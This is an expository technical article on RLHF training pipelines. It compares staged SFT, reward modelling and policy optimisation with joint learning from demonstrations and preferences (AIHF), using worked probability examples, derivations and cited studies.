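# Learning jointly from demonstrations and preferences, and the mismatch between stages in RLHF

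## How a policy is trained in stages from demonstrations and preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for doing well. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and began using it on language models in 2019. It became widely known in 2022 with ChatGPT, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still calls it the dominant paradigm for aligning language models to human preferences.

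People provide two kinds of data for training a policy. They demonstrate what it should do, and they compare things it has done. Developers usually train the policy to imitate the demonstrations, then fit a reward model to the comparisons, and finally train the policy to earn high scores from that model. Some researchers argue that finishing each stage before starting the next makes the stages work against one another, and that a single objective covering both kinds of data would do better.

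### A prompt and a balancing pole

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and gives two answers. Answer A apologises, explains briefly and offers a new date. Answer B tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Suppose there is also an answer C, which invents a family emergency.

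The same vocabulary applies to robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through a standard exercise in which a cart must balance an upright pole by moving left or right.

| Term | Chatbot | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and any words written so far | Position and speed of the cart, angle and turning speed of the pole |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) | A push to the left or right |
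| Trajectory | The prompt with a finished answer | A whole run of states and pushes |
| Policy | The probability of each answer to the prompt | The probability of each push in each state |
| Demonstration | A person's own answer to the prompt | A recording of a person keeping the pole up |
| Preference pair | Answers A and B, with a label that the judge preferred A | Two recordings, with a label on the one the judge preferred |
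| Reward model | A learned function that scores an answer to a prompt | A learned function that scores each push, summed over the run |

The cart's next state depends on the push and on physics that the policy does not control. Text is simpler because adding a given token to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. Most language-model work simplifies further by treating the whole answer as one action, scored once at the end. The formulas below do the same, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer.

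### Supervised fine-tuning

The staged pipeline took its familiar form for language models in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned its text-completion model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the policy to make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

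$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum of each token's log-probability given everything before it. If the policy can take any form, the best-fitting policy for a single prompt matches the frequencies of the responses in the data. For example, if four hurried contractors answer the student's question, one with A and three with B, the best-fitting policy gives A with probability 0.25 and B with 0.75, even if A is much better.

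In robotics, the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. The policy learns to give high probability to the recorded push in each recorded state. The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that a small error can tip the pole to an angle that no demonstrator reached, where the policy has nothing to copy and errs again. Analyses disagree about how bad this gets. Zeng and colleagues cite one in which the shortfall from the expert grows with the square of the task's length, and a newer one in which length does not have this effect. The newer result requires training to minimise the SFT loss exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

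The InstructGPT work contains an early sign that further training can lower the likelihood of demonstrations while raising human approval. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, assigning lower probability to held-out demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because the extra training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

### The reward model

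A demonstration shows one good answer and no bad ones. Comparisons supply the contrast. To turn them into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

One way to arrive at this formula is to suppose that the judge perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution), and picks whichever looks higher. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The second stage fits the reward model by maximising the probability of the labels that people actually gave, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other:

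$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \text{preferences}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If judges choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward for A is about one point higher than the reward for B. The comparisons determine only this difference, because adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the predicted probability that judges choose A.

For InstructGPT, each labeler ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. The models therefore predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would, at least on answers like those in the dataset.

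The Bradley-Terry model's assumption about people's preferences can fail even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three judges, each of whom has a coherent ranking of three answers. When their preferences are pooled, two-thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

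### Policy optimisation and its exact solution

In the third stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Left to itself this process would chase whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

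$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

This problem has an exact solution, on which much of the later theory rests. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The quantity to maximise is

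$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

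The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

With two answers, the new odds of A against B are the old odds times $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. In the example above, the SFT policy's odds of A against B were 1 to 3, and the reward learned from the comparisons was one point higher for A than for B.

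| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

At β = 1 the policy still slightly favours the answer that judges like less, because training on the demonstrations made that answer more likely. At β = 0.1 the demonstrations hardly matter. The developer's choice of β determines how much weight the demonstrations get relative to the preferences, regardless of which dataset is larger or more reliable.

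Real training only approximates this optimum, because summing over every possible answer is infeasible. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, at which a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's odds by about 5 × 10²¹ at the optimum. The limited length of the run presumably restrained their policy as much as the penalty did. They also found that optimising against the reward model made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Raising β did not fully fix this, and adding a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text worked better, though some losses remained. Even the classic pipeline therefore trained its last stage on a mix of objectives, although the added text came from pretraining rather than the demonstrations.

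### Where each dataset enters

| Stage | Data, with the number of training prompts for InstructGPT | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations (13,000) | Policy | Nothing |
| Reward modelling | Preference pairs (33,000) | Reward model | Policy |
| Policy optimisation | Prompts without human answers or labels (31,000) | Policy | Reward model and reference policy |

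The demonstrations shape the policy and, through it, the reference policy. They never enter the reward model's loss, but they affect the reward model indirectly. Most of the answers that labelers compared came from SFT models, so the demonstrations influenced which answers the reward model was trained on. Developers may also start the reward model from the SFT model's weights, though Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from other starting points. Before the third stage, they also shifted all the reward model's scores by a constant so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but this constant cancels out of $\pi^*$. None of this trains the reward model to rate a demonstration above a worse answer.

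In the basic pipeline, developers also freeze the reward model before they start training the policy. Suppose the SFT policy gives answer C, which invents an emergency, once in a hundred answers, taking that share from B, and that C hardly ever appears in the comparisons. Judges would score C one point below B, but the reward model, which has little data on C, scores it three points above. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives C 61% of the time, against 0.05% with the correct score. These numbers are invented, but in general, overestimating an answer's reward by δ multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Because the reward model is frozen, it isn't updated when the answer becomes common, and this is the distribution mismatch at the centre of the dispute.

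RLHF does not require freezing the reward model, although the staged pipeline usually does so. Lambert recounts that in their 2017 Atari work, Christiano and colleagues kept training the reward predictor on new comparisons while the agent learned. Ouyang and colleagues note that their second and third stages can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the latest policy, though only a minority of their own comparisons came from policies trained with PPO.

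### Why developers split the work

Training in stages breaks the work into familiar problems. SFT and reward modelling are ordinary supervised learning, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm optimizes a reward that stays fixed. Each stage also has its own test, which helps a team find where poor results began. SFT is tested on the probability of held-out demonstrations, the reward model on its accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the finished policy on whether people prefer it to the SFT model.

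Training in stages also saves computation. OpenAI trained one reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of every size up to 175 billion. Reward models of the largest size were less stable to train and would have made PPO need much more computation. For the 175-billion-parameter model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second) and policy optimisation took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original pretraining. Labelers preferred the result to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A joint method loses some of this saving because it has to keep revising the reward model as the policy changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that successive stages may make computation easier and that joint training may need far more of it.

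They argue that staged training wastes information, because demonstrations also reveal what people want and a reward model trained without them will be poor when preference pairs are scarce. They propose Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which fits one reward to both datasets using ideas from inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from observed behaviour. Other researchers combine the two datasets within Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues, five of whom also wrote the AIHF paper, ask why alignment needs separate stages at all. Lambert, who takes a practitioner's view, is less troubled by flaws in a single stage, arguing that later stages can make up for some noise in the SFT data and that the design of the whole sequence matters more than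 any one part.

The evidence therefore has to show whether training in stages does measurable harm, beyond what scarce data or a badly chosen β would do anyway. If it does, the evidence also has to show whether joint training removes that harm, or whether a staged pipeline would gain as much from training its reward model on the demonstrations.

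## What mathematical analysis shows about training in stages

Researchers use the phrase "distribution mismatch" for several different faults of staged training, which have different remedies. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the "distribution mismatch between the learned reward model and generated policy", but its mathematical argument is mostly about another fault: staged training produces two separate estimates of what people want and never reconciles them. The paper is a version of the AIHF paper under another title, and it appeared at a machine-learning conference under a third, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

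### Three faults under one name

The phrase fits best when a reward model scores outputs unlike those it was trained on, such as the invented family emergency. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers reduces this problem, and a reward model that scored every possible answer correctly would remove it.

A separate problem, which would remain even with a perfect reward model, is that training in stages produces two rewards and never reconciles them. SFT produces one implicitly, since every policy is optimal for some reward. Reward modelling produces the other from comparisons. Policy optimisation then combines them by a fixed rule, regardless of how much data supports each or whether both reflect the same preferences.

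The third fault is forgetting, in which training in a later stage undoes what the model learned in an earlier one. Forgetting depends on how training changes the network's weights, so it cannot be derived from a formula for the best possible policy.

The calculations below concern unreconciled rewards. Li and colleagues also ran a test on IMDb film reviews, but it concerns a reward model given unfamiliar outputs, so its result is not evidence for or against these calculations.

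### Why the staged policy adds two rewards

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and let $d_i$ be the share of demonstrations that give response $i$. A policy that can take any form will reproduce these shares exactly after SFT. To find the reward implicit in that policy, start from a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, and set β to 1. The optimal policy for a reward $r$ is then

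$$\pi(i)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

This operation is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities. Applying it to the reward $r^D_i=\log d_i$ gives back the SFT policy, because $e^{\log d_i}=d_i$ and the shares $d_i$ already sum to one.

Let $r^P$ be the reward fitted to the comparisons. Policy optimisation multiplies each SFT probability by $e^{r^P_i/\beta}$ and rescales:

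$$\pi_{\text{staged}}(i)=\frac{d_i\,e^{r^P_i/\beta}}{\sum_j d_j\,e^{r^P_j/\beta}}=\frac{e^{\,r^D_i+r^P_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\,r^D_j+r^P_j/\beta}}$$

At β = 1, the staged policy is therefore the softmax of the sum of the two rewards. If the people who wrote the demonstrations and those who judged the comparisons share the same tastes, each reward is already a complete estimate of them, and adding the rewards counts those tastes twice.

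Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with two equally good actions and one mistaken label. SFT correctly gives the actions about the same probability, but the label makes the reward model score one higher, so the final policy favours it. Fitting the reward model exactly would be worse than their description suggests. With only one comparison, the Bradley-Terry likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite and the staged policy always takes the action labelled as better. In practice, developers keep the gap finite by stopping training early or penalising large rewards.

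### What joint fitting does instead

A joint method fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the policy is the softmax of that reward, which gives A probability $\pi$. The model then assigns probability $\pi$ to a demonstration of A. It assigns the same probability to a comparison that A wins, because the Bradley-Terry formula is a softmax over two responses. One comparison therefore affects the fit exactly as much as one demonstration.

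If A accounts for $n_A$ of $n$ demonstrations and wins $m_A$ of $m$ comparisons, the log-likelihood of all the data is

$$(n_A+m_A)\log\pi+(n+m-n_A-m_A)\log(1-\pi)$$

Its maximum is at the pooled share:

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}=\frac{n_A+m_A}{n+m}=\frac{n}{n+m}\,d+\frac{m}{n+m}\,c$$

Here $d=n_A/n$ is A's share of the demonstrations and $c=m_A/m$ is its share of wins. The joint estimate averages the two policies, weighting each by its amount of data.

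Li and colleagues compare the methods in a case where people choose A and B equally often. In the data, a hundred demonstrations split evenly, but ten comparisons split 6 to 4 in favour of A. The staged policy multiplies the odds from the demonstrations, 1, by the odds from the comparisons, 6/4, and so gives A a probability of 0.6. The joint policy gives A a probability of (50 + 6)/(100 + 10), or about 0.51. Ten comparisons between equally popular responses split at least as unevenly as 6 to 4 about three times in four.

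If the datasets are swapped, so that ten demonstrations split 6 to 4 and a hundred comparisons split evenly, the staged policy again gives 0.6 and the joint policy 56/110. In both cases the staged result depends only on the proportions within each dataset, so ten observations affect it as much as ten thousand with the same split would.

The variance of the two estimates measures the same weakness over many repetitions. If both datasets are independent samples in which the true share of A is $p$, the weighted average has variance

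$$\operatorname{Var}(\pi_{\text{joint}})=\Big(\frac{n}{n+m}\Big)^2\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\Big(\frac{m}{n+m}\Big)^2\frac{p(1-p)}{m}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n+m}$$

This is the variance of a single sample of $n+m$ observations. The staged policy adds log-odds instead, and when $p$ is one half and β is 1, its variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\pi_{\text{staged}})\approx\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\Big)$$

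When responses are equally popular, the variance of the staged policy is the sum of the variances from using each dataset alone. With 100 demonstrations and 10 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for the joint policy and 0.17 for the staged one. It is about 0.05 with only the demonstrations and 0.16 with only the comparisons, so staging is noisier than using either dataset alone.

The average of 56/110 depends on how Li and colleagues weight the datasets. Their objective multiplies the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations by a coefficient α, which they describe as reflecting the relative size of the two datasets. Setting α to 10, the ratio of the dataset sizes (100 to 10), gives 56/110, while setting it to 1 would give 0.55. Joint training therefore also has a coefficient to choose, but the ratio of the dataset sizes is a natural choice when both datasets are equally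 reliable.

The average is also exact only when there are two responses. Suppose there is a third response, C. In a hundred demonstrations, A appears 40 times, B 40 times and C 20 times, and all ten comparisons are between A and B, with A winning six. The best joint fit gives C a probability of 0.2 and gives A 46/90 of the remaining 0.8, or about 0.41. In the split between A and B, the demonstrations have a weight of 80 and the comparisons 10, because the 20 demonstrations of C carry no information about whether people prefer A or B. With many responses and comparisons between many pairs, the joint fit is still a compromise between the datasets, but no simple formula gives the weights.

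### How far β can correct the staged policy

A developer who distrusts the comparisons can raise β, and one who distrusts the demonstrations can lower it. For two responses, write $\ell_d$ and $\ell_c$ for the log-odds of A in the demonstrations and the comparisons. The staged policy has log-odds $\ell_d+\ell_c/\beta$, so it reaches a target with log-odds $\ell_t$ only at

$$\beta=\frac{\ell_c}{\ell_t-\ell_d}$$

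The target in the table is the joint estimate. The third row uses the earlier example of the student's email, where one of four contractors wrote the polite answer A and judges preferred A in 73 of 100 comparisons. The last row shows the case of unlimited data and equal weights.

| Demonstrations of A | Comparisons won by A | Joint policy | Staged policy at β = 1 | β at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
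| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | About 11 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.60 | None |
| 1 of 4 | 73 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.47 | About 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | Infinite |

Raising β to 11 shrinks the accidental lead in the first row to the right size. After the swap, no value of β works, because evenly split comparisons produce a reward gap of zero, which stays zero when divided by β. Policy optimisation therefore leaves the SFT odds unchanged, even though a hundred evenly split comparisons are good evidence that people like A and B equally.

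In the email example, β = 0.5 happens to give almost exactly the joint answer. But the standard objective uses the same β for all prompts, and no single value suits all four rows. Adjusting β can correct an overall imbalance between the datasets, such as comparisons that are noisier than demonstrations on every prompt, but not differences from prompt to prompt.

Counting the demonstrations twice may hardly matter at the values of β that developers have used. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, calculate that a smaller β takes the optimal policy further from people's actual preferences. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the last row of the table would have odds of $4\times4^{50}$ in favour of A, where the first factor comes from SFT. Removing that factor would still leave A all but certain, because dividing the reward by β already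 pushes the policy to the extreme. These odds describe the optimal policy, which real training runs do not reach.

### Whether 0.94 is a mistake

The last row of the table goes beyond the examples of Li and colleagues, applying their formulas to data without any noise. People choose A 80% of the time, and both datasets reflect this perfectly. The staged policy gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx0.94$$

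The joint policy gives 0.8. Whether the difference is an error depends on the purpose of the policy.

Xiao and colleagues want the trained model to reproduce the spread of human choices. They define a preference-matching policy as the softmax of the true reward, which here means a probability of 0.8. They give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, where the right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They find the same product of reference policy and reward in standard RLHF, and show that, even with a perfect reward model, it generally matches preferences only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. They ask for matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, such as a request to suggest a drink. Matching is undesirable on factual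 questions, because if only 80% of people name the right capital of a country, the model would name the wrong one a fifth of the time.

Multiplication can also be justified as Bayesian inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence that each favour A by 4 to 1 should together favour it by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

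Whether to multiply or average therefore depends on what the 80% measures. If it is confidence that A is the correct answer, independent confirmation should raise it, but if it is the share of people who like A, a second survey that finds the same share should leave it unchanged. The Bayesian reading is also more natural when the reference is a pretrained model, which is the case Korbak and colleagues discuss. A pretrained model mainly reflects what ordinary text looks like, while the reward reflects what people want. An SFT policy has already learned from examples of what people want, so its probabilities and the reward are less likely to be independent evidence.

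Neither position calls for maximising reward alone. Korbak and colleagues point out that pure reward maximisation makes a language model produce only the highest-scoring text, and they argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation.

Much of the field nevertheless judges policies by reward. Zeng and colleagues describe testing a model after RLHF by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its answers to another policy's. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and prefers A to B 80% of the time. If ties count as half a win, the staged policy, which answers A 94% of the time, beats the joint policy, which answers A 80% of the time, in 54% of contests. A policy that always answers A would beat the joint policy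 in 56%. By this measure, double counting is an improvement whenever the two datasets agree on the better answer. If a joint method has a higher win rate in an experiment, some other effect must explain it.

The same test weakens the example in which A and B are equally popular. Under the Bradley-Terry model they have equal reward, so a policy that gives A a probability of 0.6 has the same expected reward as one that gives it 0.51. The staged policy loses reward when a small or unreliable dataset outweighs a better one. The email example, where four demonstrations outweigh a hundred comparisons at β = 1, is a more serious failure. Lowering β would fix it if the comparisons are right.

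### Remedies that keep the stages

Even a developer who wants to reproduce human choices does not have to train jointly. Xiao and colleagues keep the separate reward model but replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses. By the earlier derivation of the optimal policy, this bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference, so the optimum is the softmax of the reward alone. They also prove that no other penalty gives this optimum, apart from terms that do not affect it.

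Their first attempt showed that the reference policy had been keeping the text fluent. Perplexity, which is high when text is improbable under a model and usually low for fluent text, was about 7 for the language model OPT-1.3B with the KL penalty and about 2,344 with the entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward model generalised badly to meaningless strings, which vastly outnumber sensible answers. They then applied the bonus only to responses that were probable enough under the reference policy, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. At the best settings, this reduced their measure of the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on the larger Llama-2-7B, though the text was somewhat less fluent than with the ordinary penalty.

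A different repair follows from a formula in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, who derive the chance that a judge prefers one response from the optimal policy itself:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,e^{r(y_w)/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,e^{r(y_w)/\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\,e^{r(y_l)/\beta}}$$

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model follows from assuming a uniform reference, but an SFT policy is not uniform. A developer could instead keep the SFT probabilities in the formula while fitting the reward model. The reward would then need to account only for what the SFT odds don't explain. If the demonstrations and the preferences both favour one of two responses 80% of the time, the fitted reward gap between them is zero, and policy optimisation leaves the probability of the favoured response at 0.8.

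Both repairs remove the double counting, but neither weights the datasets by size. With a hundred demonstrations split evenly between the two responses and ten comparisons that favour A by 6 to 4, both repairs give A a probability of 0.6, because the comparisons completely override the demonstrations. Pooling the data gives 0.51. In this two-response example, however, a staged pipeline could also pool the data by fitting the reward model to both datasets, freezing it, and then optimising the policy with an entropy bonus. The result would be identical to the joint policy. The example therefore supports using the demonstrations to learn the reward, but it gives no reason to update the reward and the policy together. That reason has to come from language models, where the likelihood of a demonstration is hard to compute because it is infeasible to sum over all possible responses.

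The joint estimate can also be wrong if training starts from a policy that is not uniform. Suppose that a pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.25, that people choose A 80% of the time in unlimited demonstrations and comparisons, and that the joint objective weights the two datasets equally, with β = 1 and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the comparisons alone requires a reward gap of 1.39. Fitting the demonstrations alone requires 2.48, because the reward must also offset the higher probability that the pretrained model gives B. The best compromise is a gap of 2.03, and the resulting policy gives A a probability of only 0.72. Putting the starting probabilities into the preference formula, as in the equation above, restores 0.8. Li and colleagues derive such a version before they adopt the uniform case. Joint training therefore avoids contradictory rewards only if one reward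 lies behind both datasets and both parts of the objective describe human choice in the same way.

### Responses that the demonstrations miss

Li and colleagues also give an example with 50 possible responses, some of which never occur in the demonstrations. SFT gives those responses a probability of zero, and policy optimisation multiplies that zero by a positive number, so the staged policy never produces them, no matter how much the judges liked them. The joint policy can learn about them from the comparisons.

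The numbers in this example favour that conclusion. There are about 2,000 demonstrations and 245,000 comparisons, or 200 for each pair of responses if they are spread evenly. People's true choices are almost uniform across the 50 responses, so the comparisons alone would determine each reward with a standard error of about 0.02, and the demonstrations can add very little. Most of the joint policy's advantage must come from no longer multiplying by the SFT probabilities, which the entropy bonus would also achieve. The gap in the demonstrations is also not an ordinary accident of sampling, since 2,000 random draws from a nearly uniform distribution would include each response about 40 times. Because the responses are almost equally good, leaving some out reduces variety but hardly lowers the reward.

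Real comparisons are also less likely to include responses missing from the demonstrations. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labelers compared came from SFT models, so the labelers would rarely have seen a response that training on the demonstrations had made very improbable. If neither dataset contains a response, a joint fit on a finite list of responses also pushes its probability to zero.

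A language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, because its final step is a softmax over tokens. The probability can still be very small, and how much that matters depends on β. Suppose the SFT policy makes a good answer a million times less probable than a mediocre one. For the optimal policy to make the two equally probable, the good answer's reward must be 13.8 points higher at β = 1, but only 0.28 points higher at β = 0.02. The optimal policy can therefore recover the good answer easily when β is small.

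Training may still fail to find the good answer. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the policy produces, and this policy would need about a million attempts at the prompt to produce the good one. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target policy from reaching it. Here, the target policy includes the good answer, but the algorithm is unlikely to reach that policy. A joint method that trains its policy on the policy's own samples has the same problem.

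Xiao and colleagues looked for near-zero probabilities in practice. They sampled two responses to each prompt and calculated one response's share of the pair's combined probability under the reference policy. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. The likely result is what they call preference collapse, in which the trained policy disregards minority opinions.

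Length may explain much of this pattern, as they acknowledge. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, an answer with 20 more tokens is about a million times less probable. But a long answer has far more possible wordings. A model might apologise in most of its replies to the professor and still give each exact wording of the apology a tiny probability. Shares for pairs of exact texts therefore make a given opinion or kind of answer look rarer than it is.

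It can also be useful for a reference policy to give some responses zero probability. Zeng and colleagues describe a prompt with three responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only preference data favour the first over the second. The staged policy gives the first response a probability of 1. DPO's loss has minimisers that give the third response a positive probability, although the data contain no information about it, and Zeng and colleagues count this against DPO. Multiplying by the reference policy's zero excludes good responses in the 50-response example, but here it excludes an untested one. A developer who removes that multiplication therefore needs comparisons that cover answers like the invented emergency.

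## One reward fitted to both kinds of data: the AIHF objective and algorithm

AIHF trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, with a procedure from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It can't fit a joint reward by counting demonstrations and comparisons because a language model has far too many possible responses.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood

IRL looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy under a given reward. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. An older version, maximum-entropy IRL, narrows the options using a list of features, such as the angle of the pole or the politeness of an answer. It considers only policies whose average features match those of the demonstrations, and selects the most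 random one.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, put the task differently. Each candidate reward $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, implies an optimal policy $\pi_\theta$. The best reward is the one whose policy makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

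Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount below one that makes later steps count for less, and $\mathcal H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. This is a bilevel problem. The upper level chooses a reward, and the lower level, which is the upper level's constraint, finds the best policy for that reward. The entropy bonus allows for human error. Without it, the optimal policy would normally give a slightly mistimed push a probability of zero, and one mistake in a recording would rule out an otherwise good reward.

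If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the maximum-likelihood and maximum-entropy problems have the same solution. The likelihood is then also concave in the weights, so an algorithm that reaches a point where the gradient is zero has found a reward that maximizes the likelihood. Neither result extends to neural-network rewards.

Earlier algorithms solved a whole reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward. The 2022 algorithm instead improves the policy once, adjusts the reward once, and repeats. AIHF alternates in the same way.

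A learned reward can also remain useful after the conditions in which people gave the demonstrations change. If an engineer fits a heavier pole to the cart, the recorded pushes are wrong, but the engineer can still use a reward for keeping the pole upright to train a new policy.

### Learning a reward from written answers

In their tutorial on language models, Zeng and colleagues treat a whole answer as one action and replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty. The upper level is then the ordinary SFT objective, with the added requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. This requirement alone excludes almost nothing, because any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, provided that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer. With a perfectly flexible reward, IRL therefore ends at the same policy as SFT. Any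 advantage of IRL over SFT must come from how the reward network generalises, or from training on the policy's own answers, which SFT never does.

The tutorial reports a test of IRL with demonstrations alone. The starting model was Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. IRL reused UltraChat, with its answers as the preferred responses and the policy's own as the rejected ones. The average score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which trains the policy directly on the same contrast without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. Since IRL used no new demonstrations, it seems to have extracted more from the old ones than SFT had. But the comparison lacks a model given an equal amount of extra SFT, and SPIN's drop in the second round suggests that the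 settings mattered a good deal.

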